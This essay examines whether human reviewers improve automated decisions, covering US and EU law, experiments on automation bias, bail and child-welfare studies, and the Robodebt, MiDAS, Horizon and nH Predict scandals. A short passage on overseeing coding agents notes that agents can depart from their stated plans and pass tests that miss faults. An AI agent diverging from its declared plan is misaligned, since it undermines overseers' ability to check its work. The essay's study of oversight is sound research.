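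The unions also gained bargaining power. A collective agreement can waive the law if it does so explicitly and protects workers from algorithmic management in some other way. Employers who dislike the law's procedure therefore have a reason to negotiate with a union about their software. The machinists in Noble's history of machine tools seldom got to take part in such negotiations.

### Federal attempts to override the states

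Some politicians in Washington want to stop states from making such laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. President Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 law for its rules on algorithmic discrimination. But an executive order can't repeal a state statute, and the efforts in Congress had "sputtered" by the autumn of 2026, according to National Law Review's *Colorado's Revamped AI Law Charts a New Course* (2026).

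The immediate threat to Colorado's law is a lawsuit that the AI company xAI filed over the 2024 version in April 2026 and the Justice Department joined within weeks, according to AI CERTs, a certification company. The following month, the legislature rewrote the law, removing the duties on discrimination that the executive order had attacked but keeping human review. The suit continues, and under a court order the attorney general can't enforce the new law until 14 days after the judge rules on a request by xAI to block it. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026) explains that xAI has 28 days from the adoption of the final rules to make that request, and might not make it. The law will take effect on 1 January 2027, but no one yet knows when the state will be able to enforce it.

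### Does Jones's contrast survive?

Jones described Europe as guaranteeing human involvement and America as trusting full automation. By the end of 2026, two American states had written duties of human review into law, while the EU had delayed its own by sixteen months. The reversal is smaller than it looks, because California's rule on dismissals starts only five months before the AI Act's. Article 22 of the GDPR has also applied throughout, so in December 2026 a warehouse worker in Lyon, unlike one in Los Angeles, could invoke a rule against solely automated dismissal.

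More importantly, the laws no longer divide neatly between Europe and the United States. The EU and California both forbid an employer to leave a dismissal entirely to a machine, though the EU allows exceptions. Britain and Colorado generally let the machine decide, with human review afterwards if the worker asks. Jones's contrast between Europe and the United States fits loans better. A bank in Denver may refuse an applicant by computer and offer a review later, but a bank in Frankfurt may do so only under one of the exceptions in Article 22.

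Jones also thought the two traditions had different reasons for their rules. In this respect the American laws are more traditional than they look, because legislators mostly gave unions checks on accuracy, although the unions had spoken of dignity. The corroboration required by California's SB 947 resembles the verification that Congress required in 1988 before an agency could cut benefits because of a computer match. In both cases somebody has to check the facts before the computer's result can count against a person. The 1988 law also made the agency tell the person what it had found and allow time to contest it, which SB 947 doesn't require of an employer. Colorado's disclosures and corrections follow the pattern of the credit laws of the 1970s, and lenders can use their existing federal notices to meet some of the requirements.

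Europe's AI Act also treats human oversight as a way to reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It requires the overseer to understand the system but not to listen to the worker. The older European approach survives in the GDPR and Britain's version of it, which let people express their view and contest a decision. But that opportunity can come after the decision, so none of these laws by itself guarantees that the worker could tell someone about her scanner before she lost her job.

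## Do human reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Even a reviewer who meets Colorado's definition could make decisions worse, because anyone who can correct a wrong decision can also overturn a right one.

Suppose a benefits agency's software decides 200 claims a day and gets 10 of them wrong. A reviewer checks all 200, catches 4 of the 10 mistakes and wrongly overturns 3 percent of the 190 correct decisions, or 5.7 a day on average. Six of the software's mistakes remain and the reviewer adds 5.7, so the total rises from 10 to 11.7. More than half of the reviewer's changes were for the worse, even though the reviewer left 97 percent of the correct decisions alone.

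| Machine's mistakes in 200 cases | Share the reviewer catches | Share of correct decisions wrongly overturned | Mistakes after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 3% | 11.7 |
| 10 | 60% | 3% | 9.7 |
| 10 | 40% | 2% | 9.8 |
| 20 | 40% | 3% | 17.4 |
| 2 | 40% | 3% | 7.1 |

Review lowers the total number of errors only if the reviewer fixes more decisions than they spoil. With 10 machine errors, this reviewer would have to catch 6 of them, or wrongly overturn no more than about 2.1 percent of the correct decisions. In the last two rows, only the number of machine errors changes. The reviewer helps when the software makes 20 mistakes and does harm when it makes 2, and the tipping point is about 14. If an agency improves its software without changing the review, the review can therefore start to add more errors than it removes.

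The table weights all mistakes equally. If the mistakes the reviewer fixes are mostly wrongful refusals and the ones the reviewer introduces are mostly undeserved grants, the agency might reasonably accept more mistakes overall.

### Spotting a false match

Real reviewers can be much more likely than this one to catch a mistake, but also much more likely to overturn a correct decision. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers depends on the face recognition algorithm*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) tested 801 untrained volunteers on pairs of photographs. Each volunteer saw three pairs showing the same person and nine showing different people whom a commercial algorithm had scored as similar enough to match at some security settings.

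The volunteers rejected about 91 percent of the false matches from the loosest settings and about 79 percent of those from the strictest. But they accepted only 67 percent of the true matches. If the agency's reviewer performed as the volunteers did at the strictest setting, the reviewer would catch about 8 of the 10 mistakes but also overturn about 63 correct decisions.

That calculation is unfavorable to the volunteers. Edakoth and colleagues chose difficult pairs, including the true matches that the algorithm had scored lowest, and counted "I am not sure" as a rejection. They also showed the volunteers three times as many false pairs as true ones, which may have made them suspicious. A wrongly rejected match at a border might lead only to a second look at the passport, while a false match in a police investigation could lead to an arrest.

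The fall from 91 to 79 percent is more informative. A stricter setting lets fewer false matches through, but the faces in those that remain tend to look alike to people too, so the reviewer has a harder time catching the mistakes. Volunteers also accepted false matches nearly twice as often with one algorithm as with another, among four of comparable accuracy. An agency that compares products on accuracy alone would miss this difference.

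### Experiments with advice

Edakoth and colleagues didn't tell the volunteers what the algorithm had decided. Reviewers at work usually know, and this can make them look less carefully. In 1999 the psychologists Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick published an experiment in which students operated a simple flight simulator, some of them with a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Students with the aid did worse at monitoring than students without it. They showed two forms of automation bias, missing events the aid didn't flag (errors of omission) and following its wrong advice when accurate instruments contradicted it (errors of commission).

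Twenty years later, Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked online workers to predict how criminal defendants would behave before trial. Workers who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than workers who didn't, but less accurately than the score alone. They also used the scores in ways that widened racial differences in their predictions.

Many later experiments had similar results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It measured effects with Hedges' g, roughly the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.64, a medium to large effect, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

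One of the experiments shows how both results can hold at once. People trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time, the AI 73 percent, and the two together 69 percent. A manager will conclude that the AI helps the staff if he compares the joint score with the staff's own, but that the staff get in the way if he compares it with the AI's.

The same researchers also tested people on photographs of birds. People alone scored 81 percent, the AI alone 73 percent, and the two together 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task also know better when to distrust the machine. Across all the experiments, combining people and AI produced a gain of 0.46 over the better of the two when people were better alone, and a loss of 0.54 when the AI was. This is awkward for laws on human oversight, because institutions have the strongest reason to buy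 software when it outperforms their staff.

In more than 95 percent of the systems, a human made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the bank's clerk does. Most tasks involved choosing from a fixed set of options, and the average loss on these was 0.27. Tasks that involved creating something, such as a text or an image, showed a small average gain that could have been due to chance.

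Reviewers may also fail to prevent discrimination. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran an experiment with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending choices with advice from an AI system. They were as likely to follow advice from a discriminatory system as from one programmed to be fair. Participants said in interviews that they put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

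### Judges with risk scores

Online workers have little at stake, and the defendants they judge are only descriptions on a screen. Judges are trained and decide real cases, but their decisions are harder to check. A missed court date shows that the prediction behind a release was wrong, but nobody finds out whether a defendant kept in jail would have turned up.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, got around this problem by studying bail cases in a large mid-Atlantic city. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, so the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, and the economists used those judges' results to estimate what would have happened if everyone below that score had gone free. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that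 a judge didn't count as less accurate just for being more lenient.

The data covered 37,855 cases and 62 judges between 2016 and 2020. Judges overrode the algorithm in 18 percent of cases, including more than half of those in which it recommended detention. At the judges' existing release rates, these overrides raised the share of released defendants who missed court or faced a new arrest by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70 percent did no better than chance.

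The other 10 percent did better than the algorithm. These judges had about as much experience as their colleagues but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. In a survey, they attached more importance to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges attached more importance to demographic factors such as race. It would be hard to let only the better judges override the algorithm, because the estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify them.

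These judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which tended to last less than five minutes, and they rarely asked the defendant anything. The study is therefore strong evidence about decisions based on written reports, but weaker evidence about decisions judges make after hearing from the defendant.

Findings about one bail algorithm don't carry over to another, and elsewhere the algorithm may have performed worse than the judges. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analysed early data from the first randomised trial of giving judges the Public Safety Assessment, a bail score, and suggested that the score's recommendations might be harsher than necessary. *Man and machine* (2026), a survey of research on judges and AI, describes a comparison in which the same score's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges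 working alone did.

In sentencing, people can disagree about what counts as a mistake. In the early 2000s Virginia began giving judges risk scores for nonviolent felony offenders, partly to keep low-risk ones out of jail and prison. Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, compared defendants whose scores fell just on either side of the cut-off. Those who barely qualified for a recommendation of diversion from jail or prison were 6 percentage points less likely to be locked up, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So judges did take the scores into account, but they diverted fewer than half of the people recommended for diversion. The overall incarceration rate for nonviolent offenders didn't fall, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

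Age explains much of this. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so they received higher risk scores, but judges have long treated youth as a reason for leniency. After Virginia adopted the scores, young defendants' chance of incarceration rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants'. The increase would have been 15 points if judges had fully followed the recommendations. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) report that full compliance would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for young defendants.

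People who think sentencing should only prevent crime will see the judges' leniency as a failure of discretion, while those who think a 19-year-old is less to blame than a 40-year-old will say that the score measured only part of what matters in sentencing. The bail judges can't defend their decisions by appealing to blame, because the law let them consider only the risk of misconduct before trial.

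### The faulty scores in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human reviewers comes from a software fault. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, workers on a child welfare hotline decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. Starting in August 2016, they saw a score from 1 to 20 that predicted the children's risk of further harm, measured by later reports and removals from home. The county later discovered that the system had miscalculated some of the inputs, so workers had been seeing wrong scores.

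*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used data on 11,802 referrals from before and after the launch to recalculate the scores and compare them with the workers' decisions. Among referrals with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers sent almost 60 percent of those that should have scored higher to investigation, and around 30 percent of the rest. The investigators' later decisions suggest that the workers had noticed a real difference between the families. Investigators opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15 percent of the other families in that band.

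Workers could also resist a high score. The system labelled the highest-risk referrals as mandatory investigations, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to turn one down. Even so, workers and supervisors sent only 66 percent of these referrals to investigation. When the label was an error, they still sent 57 percent to investigation, which is a less impressive result. Below this highest-risk group, workers showed no clear tendency to correct scores that were too high.

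Most of the errors in the scores were small, and De-Arteaga and colleagues could study only the errors the fault produced. But the study is valuable because the workers were handling real reports about children, and no ethics board would let researchers deliberately show them false scores.

The hotline study also differs from the bail study in what the reviewers had to detect. The hotline's software used wrong data, and workers could see in the county's records a history that the score did not reflect. The bail algorithm was working as intended, and most judges who disagreed with it made worse predictions. People may be better at noticing that a machine's data is wrong than at predicting behaviour from correct data. If so, the warehouse manager has a good chance of discovering the broken scanner, provided he looks at something other than the score.

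De-Arteaga and colleagues name several conditions that probably helped the workers catch mistakes. The workers had access to the original records and time to read them, and they had learned to screen calls before the score existed. They also saw only a number, with no explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault or persuaded them that they didn't need to open the records.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

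The simplest reason reviewers miss mistakes is that they see the machine's answer and defer to it instead of looking for another. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that people agree with an AI system more often if they see its decision before forming their own. A bank could therefore have the clerk record a view before the score appears, though this would use up some of the time the software was supposed to save. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua found that recruiters with lower-quality AI learned to work with it better and improved their performance, an effect driven by the more experienced recruiters. Managers should expect staff to pay less attention as the software gets better.

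Some reviewers agree with the machine selectively rather than deferring to it. Kentucky introduced a bail score as a reform but left judges free to ignore it. According to *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), they ignored recommendations of leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white ones. The racial gap in releases widened, and the total number of releases didn't rise. An auditor who tested only the score would have missed the disparity, because it arose from how judges used the score.

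Lack of time is more a staffing problem than a psychological one. The reviewer with 200 claims has 2.4 minutes for each in an eight-hour day without breaks. Green, who now teaches at the University of Michigan, told the Financial Times that overseers have tight schedules and many cases to get through, according to the Ford School's *In the Media* (2025). An agency can fix this by hiring more reviewers, but it may have bought the software to avoid that expense.

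Workers lose skill more slowly, through the lack of practice that worried Bainbridge. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether hotline workers hired after the score was introduced would do as well as those hired before. A study in the first year or so after a launch can't show this, so an agency with good early results would need to repeat the test once most of its staff have never worked without the software.

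A reviewer may notice a mistake and approve it anyway. The economist Albright studied a natural experiment in which bail judges received algorithmic recommendations in some cases but not in others. Lenient recommendations increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30 to 40 percent. Albright attributes this to reduced blame, since a judge who releases someone who then offends can point to the recommendation. A harsh recommendation could have the opposite effect. Employers can also pressure reviewers to agree with the software, for example by requiring a supervisor's approval to disagree or by judging staff on how closely they follow it. Staff using UnitedHealth's nH Predict were allegedly judged this way.

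These causes need different remedies. A warning about automation bias could reduce deference, but it would not help a reviewer who has two minutes per case or fears a reprimand for disagreeing.

### Generative AI and agents

Most of this evidence concerns scores and classifiers that are simple by current standards. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the meta-analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the results. The October 2026 edition covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier review. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI by itself, the combination fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The older pattern therefore also holds for generative AI.

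Explanations made no significant difference in the 2024 review, but in the new one people improved more when the AI gave explanations. Teams also did better when people and AI handled separate parts of the task. These are correlations across very different experiments, so they don't prove that either feature caused the improvement. But dividing the work is a plausible alternative to having a person approve everything. A benefits agency could let software compare incomes with the limit and have its staff read the letters in which claimants describe their circumstances.

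If someone sued over a debt doesn't respond, a court can give the creditor a default judgment, but a reviewer should first check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026), an AI assistant raised reviewers' accuracy by 5.3 percentage points and cut the time they spent on each requirement by more than a quarter. Their errors on the requirement about the balance of the debt fell by 62 percent. This is encouraging evidence for interface design, but the study measured how well people checked creditors' papers with AI help, not how well they would catch a wrong automated decision.

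There is less evidence about people who supervise AI agents. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers, criticizes most work on oversight for testing artificial tasks or being largely conceptual. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on experienced developers who take shortcuts when overseeing coding agents. The developers treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it will do, and assume that code is correct if it passes its automated tests. Both habits save time, but an agent can depart from its plan, and a test catches only the faults it was written to catch. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that because companies train models partly on human feedback, users who approve careless work may teach the next model to produce more of it.

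That research shows how supervision can go wrong, but not how many of an agent's mistakes people catch or how many good actions they block, and the table at the start requires both numbers.

*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) is a three-month field study of eight tutors who reviewed conversations between statistics students and an AI learning assistant. The tutors found the work repetitive and couldn't tell whether their corrections changed anything. The researchers then added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read, which made the task more stimulating, and a sharing feature that gave them some contact with one another. The tutors still doubted that their corrections mattered, with some reason, since the course used their feedback to update the assistant only once. Faas and colleagues conclude that a better interface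 can't make up for a missing connection between what an overseer reports and what the system does. They didn't measure how many mistakes the tutors caught, but reviewers who think nobody will act on their corrections have little reason to look for mistakes.

### Should institutions have to prove that oversight works?

Green (2021) reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people mostly can't perform the required oversight. Second, because the policies offer a safeguard that doesn't work, they make questionable algorithms look acceptable and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for the harm those algorithms cause.

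Green would require an agency to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all, and to show that research supports the form of human oversight it plans. The public would then review this justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only with approval. At present, legislators usually require a human first, and researchers find out years later whether the human helped. Keeping a human in the loop was still becoming the default safeguard in American public-sector policy in May 2026, according to *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026).

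Some human reviewers can catch the machine's mistakes, as the hotline workers and the best tenth of the bail judges did. But nobody could have identified those judges by job title or years of service, which is a good reason to test reviewers.

Testing can be difficult. Angelova and colleagues needed tens of thousands of cases and a court that assigned them almost randomly, and a small town's housing office has neither. The office could run a simpler test by mixing old files with known answers into a reviewer's queue, some with a correct machine decision attached and some with a wrong one. After a few weeks it would have rough estimates of how many mistakes the reviewer catches and how many correct decisions they wrongly overturn. No claimant's case would depend on the result. The test would be less realistic than the Allegheny study, especially if staff learned to recognise the planted files,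 but much better than assuming that the review works.

Another objection is that review has purposes besides accuracy. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* (2026) observes that people may prefer human judgement because they consider it morally better or more legitimate than a rule. Crootof and colleagues list nine roles, several of which a reviewer could fill without correcting anything, such as giving reasons or showing respect. On this view, a rise from 10 mistakes a day to 11.7 could be worth accepting.

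That depends on what the agency gets in return for the extra mistakes. The reviewer in the example reads files and never meets a claimant, so the review doesn't give anyone a hearing. If the agency says that review is for the sake of dignity, it can still follow Green's proposal and provide evidence, for instance by finding out whether claimants had a chance to speak and felt heard. It should also publish the review's effect on accuracy, because some people who get a wrong decision would have got the right one from the machine.

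## What happened when institutions removed human judgement?

Reviewers can add mistakes as well as remove them, so an institution might reasonably consider doing without reviewers. Some institutions have largely done so, and others kept people but gave them little reason or power to disagree with the computer. Public inquiries and courts have examined several of these cases in detail. Most of the software was simple; for example, the calculation behind Australia's scandal was simple division.

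### Robodebt

Australian law bases working-age benefits on what a person earned in each fortnight. Employers tell the tax office what they paid over a longer period, often a year. For years the Department of Human Services compared the employers' figures with what people had declared, and picked the files with the largest differences. A compliance officer then read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. Officers reviewed about 20,000 files a year.

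In 2014, staff in the department's compliance branch, under pressure to do more, proposed a cheaper method. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (barnoldlaw, 2023) reproduces the Royal Commission's overview, which describes a plan to pursue 866,857 possible overpayments from three financial years. Scott Morrison, then social services minister, approved the plan's development in February 2015. The government presented the package containing it as fraud prevention and debt recovery, and expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

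The savings depended on keeping officials out of the process. A person whose figures didn't match their employer's received a letter and had to explain the difference online. Staff deliberately left the compliance division's phone number off the letters. If the person did not reply, or agreed with the employer's figure, the computer spread that figure evenly over the period the employer had given.

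Suppose a woman earns A$26,000 between July and December, loses her job, and claims benefits from January to June. She declares everything correctly. Her employer reports A$26,000 for the financial year, which has 26 fortnights, so the computer attributes A$1,000 of earnings to each. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose also that the full benefit is A$500 a fortnight, that the first A$100 of earnings doesn't count, and that each further dollar reduces the benefit by 50 cents.

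| | July to December (13 fortnights) | January to June (13 fortnights) |
|---|---|---|
| Actual earnings per fortnight | A$2,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$500 |
| Benefit due on the averaged figure | Not claimed | A$50 |
| Supposed overpayment per fortnight | None | A$450 |

Over 13 fortnights, the supposed overpayment comes to A$5,850. The scheme could automatically add a 10 percent penalty, bringing the bill to A$6,435, although she owes nothing. She could get this bill by answering honestly, because her income for the year was A$26,000 and nobody warned her how the department would use the answer.

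Averaging would have worked for someone who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. The department had occasionally used it before, usually with the person's agreement and other evidence that their income was steady, according to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023). But the human services department's own 2014 analysis found that just over 95 percent of averaged debts differed from the amount staff calculated by hand.

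Lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the policy, warned in 2014 that income averaging might not be consistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention averaging, and stated that the way officials assessed income would not change.

The harm became public soon after September 2016, when the department began sending 20,000 letters a week. By January 2017 newspapers were reporting many cases of people with plainly wrong debts, some of whom had first heard of them from a debt collector. As of 27 January, 99,404 people, 76 percent of those who had gone through the online system, had debts based on averaging, according to the department's count, which barnoldlaw reproduces.

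The government kept the scheme going for almost three more years. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated and, after considerable input from the department, reported in April 2017 that the system calculated debts accurately from the information available. Tribunal members cancelled individual debts because an average couldn't prove what someone had earned. The tribunal did not publish these decisions, and the department corrected each case while continuing to average everyone else's income. Two Federal Court cases in 2019 forced the government to take advice from its most senior legal adviser, who concluded that averaging alone could not establish a debt. The government stopped relying on averaging alone that November. It later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts.

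### After the Royal Commission

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), led by Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations, and its harshest findings were about individuals. It concluded that Mark Withnell, a human services official, had engaged in deliberate conduct designed to mislead Cabinet. But it could not conclude that two other officials who had worked on the wording intended to mislead anyone.

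The commission also criticised two ministers. It rejected "as untrue" Morrison's evidence that officials had told him averaging was an established practice. It also found that Stuart Robert, a later minister, had publicly defended the debts with statistics he knew could not be right. Shorten, a minister in the next government and a political opponent of both men, quotes these findings in *Transcript by The Hon Bill Shorten MP*.

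Holmes referred six people to Australia's new National Anti-Corruption Commission. The commission's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two of them had engaged in serious corrupt conduct, Withnell by intentionally misleading officials at the social services department in 2015, and Serena Wilson, a senior official there, by intentionally misleading the Ombudsman in 2017. The commission cleared the other four of corruption. It referred nobody for prosecution, because the key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal court and the remaining evidence was too weak.

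Morrison (2026), in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct*, welcomed the outcome, saying that it cleared him of misleading Cabinet and supported his evidence that averaging was a longstanding practice. Averaging did predate the scheme, but from 2015 an average alone could create a debt.

The government has been slower to change the rules on automation. Holmes recommended creating a consistent legal framework for automated decisions, publishing the rules that the software applies, and setting up a body to audit them. Consultation on a framework ended in January 2025, but by November 2026 the government had not said when it would publish a draft, according to *Lo ngại rủi ro khi AI tham gia quyết định hành chính*, a Vietnamese news agency report from Tin Tức TTXVN. In September 2026, the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced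 a bill that would require agencies to tell people about automated decisions, explain them and review them on request. It was still before the lower house.

The same report covers a warning from the Centre for Public Integrity, an Australian research organisation, about a tool that sets how much home care older people receive. The tool often underestimates their needs, and assessors are not allowed to correct its results, even when they have just visited the person's home and know the result is wrong.

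### MiDAS

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated accusations of fraud. It began developing the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, with private contractors in 2011, and wanted the software to make as many of the decisions in the claims process as possible, according to the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) lists the aims as efficiency, less fraud and more revenue.

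In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes how MiDAS worked. If an employer's wage records didn't fit a person's claim, MiDAS sent the person a questionnaire. It classified anyone who failed to answer within 10 days online, or 14 days by post, as having committed fraud. It did the same to people who chose certain multiple-choice answers, even if they also stated that any false information was unintentional. Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. The software then issued the notices, added a penalty of up to four times the overpayment, and could seize tax refunds and take money from wages.

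CSG, a consulting firm that advised the agency, had recommended that the system propose a decision and an examiner review it. An examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. CSG also wanted to change a culture in which staff hesitated to find fraud because the penalties seemed too harsh. Even this plan would have made it harder for an examiner to side with the claimant. The agency rejected it and let the computer issue findings without review, usually at night.

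The agency later reviewed 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The computer alone had made 40,195 of them, and reviewers reversed 85 percent. An investigator had taken part in the other 22,589, and reviewers reversed 44 percent, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). (The more familiar figure of 93 percent comes from an earlier stage, when the state had reviewed 22,427 cases, as the Associated Press (2017) reported.)

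The gap between 85 and 44 percent doesn't measure how much the investigators helped, because the agency did not assign cases to them at random and theirs may have been stronger to begin with. In most reversals, the claimant had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to defraud anyone, so the injustice lay in the accusation and the penalty.

A 44 percent reversal rate is still very high for decisions in which a person took part. One reason is that staff could apply the same decision rules as the computer, including the rule that treated a failure to respond as fraud. Another is that staff who averaged wages over a three-month quarter were repeating by hand the error behind Robodebt. When the state was about halfway through reviewing the cases with staff involvement, 72 percent of the reversals concerned wages averaged this way, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance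 Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). If a man earned $6,500 in five weeks and was then laid off, averaging would show him earning $500 in each of the quarter's 13 weeks, including eight in which he had no job.

Patti Jo Cahoo, who gave the court case its name, stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. An examiner opened a fraud file on her in May 2014, and the system posted a questionnaire to her online account, which she didn't answer. A year later, the agency demanded that she repay $7,095 in benefits and pay a $28,380 penalty. Cahoo admitted that she had deleted some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming. This was careless, but hardly evidence that she had lied to get benefits two years earlier.

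People outside the agency helped expose the problem. Gray, a law professor who with a colleague had asked the US Department of Labor to investigate, told Michigan Public (2015) that MiDAS produced far more fraud findings per case than human staff had. Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who had once run the agency, testified that he had recommended against the fraud rules internally and that nobody acted on his advice. The director, Sharon Moffet-Massey, switched off the automatic findings in August 2015 after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. When the Labor Department objected to automated fraud findings the next month, she replied that the agency's staff had found no rule against them, according to a later opinion of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan.

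Michigan has since banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer identifies. But the victims waited years for compensation. Grant Bauserman protested on time against a demand for $19,910, but the state's unemployment agency took his tax refund anyway. Months later, it conceded that he had been eligible for benefits. In *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), four of the Michigan Supreme Court's seven justices held that people in his position could seek damages from the state for violating their constitutional rights. The state eventually agreed to a $20 million settlement.

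### Horizon

In Britain, the people accused on the basis of computer records were subpostmasters, who are mostly self-employed and run post office branches under contract. From 1999 the Post Office replaced their paper accounts with Horizon, a system built by ICL, which later became part of Fujitsu. The project had started as a plan to computerise branch counters and to reduce fraud by paying benefits with swipe cards. The benefits department withdrew, but the Post Office kept the accounting system.

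When Horizon showed a cash shortfall, the Post Office required the subpostmaster to cover it. With paper accounts, a subpostmaster could check the entries for a mistake. Horizon gave them only a limited view of their own transactions and no way to record on the system that they disputed a shortfall. They could telephone a helpline, but many paid with their own money or signed accounts they knew were wrong, and signing exposed them to a charge of false accounting.

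People made every important decision after Horizon produced its figures. Investigators interviewed the subpostmasters, lawyers prosecuted them, and judges and juries convicted them. Horizon was therefore decision support, but human judgement no longer included any serious doubt about its figures. Legal Cheek's *Government considers ending ‘computer is right’ rule following Horizon scandal* (2025) puts the number of wrongful prosecutions that followed at more than 900.

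English law had recently made such doubt harder to raise. Under the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984, prosecutors who relied on a computer record had to show that the computer had been working properly. The Law Commission, which advises on law reform, considered this impractical and thought that most computer errors were either obvious or the result of bad data entry. Parliament repealed the requirement in 1999. Courts then presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence that it wasn't. In Horizon cases, Fujitsu and the Post Office held most of that evidence, and the Post Office was often also the prosecutor.

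Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* recalls that the magazine first published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009. The Post Office later spent more than £100 million of public money trying to stop subpostmasters from proving that its Horizon software was at fault. The subpostmasters won in the High Court in 2019, when the judge found that software errors had caused shortfalls. In 2024 Parliament took the extraordinary step of quashing hundreds of convictions by statute.

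The legal presumption that software works remained in force after the Horizon convictions were overturned. In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether prosecutors should once again have to show that software works before they can rely on it. It also asked which kinds of digital evidence a new rule should cover, because the same burden of proof may not suit both a text message and an accounting system. The ministry warned that a change could slow prosecutions, and that no rule of evidence would deal with a prosecutor who deliberately withholds documents, as happened in the Horizon cases. It is unclear whether the ministry has since settled on a new rule.

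In 2026 the police were still investigating, and the solicitors' regulator had referred the Post Office's former chief lawyer to a disciplinary tribunal for failing to give oral evidence to the public inquiry. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions had itself prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters, with support from the Post Office, and that critics accused it of reviewing those cases too slowly.

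### nH Predict

UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, kept people in the process but allegedly measured them by how closely they followed the software. Its subsidiary naviHealth managed care for older people who had left hospital for a nursing home or rehabilitation centre. naviHealth's program, nH Predict, estimated how many days of care each patient would need by comparing them with records of earlier patients.

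Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in November 2023 that managers had set targets for the case managers who handled these patients. Stays had to be within 3 percent of the predicted length in 2022 and within 1 percent in 2023, which is less than five hours for a predicted stay of 20 days. Former staff said they could be disciplined or fired for missing the target. A case manager could formally disagree with the prediction, but each patient who recovered slowly would count against her.

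The same month, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth. One patient, Gene Lokken, was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. UnitedHealth stopped paying for his rehabilitation after 19 days, and his family paid for his care until he died the following year. The families alleged that nH Predict had a 90 percent error rate, on the grounds that patients who appealed won about nine times out of ten. That figure can't describe all the denials, since only a tiny fraction of patients appealed and they probably had better cases. But it does suggest that many people who didn't appeal would have won.

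UnitedHealth replied that it doesn't use nH Predict to decide coverage. It said the tool is a guide that helps families and care providers plan, and that coverage depends on Medicare's criteria and the patient's insurance plan. Both sides could be partly right if a person formally decides coverage but has a target to match the tool's prediction.

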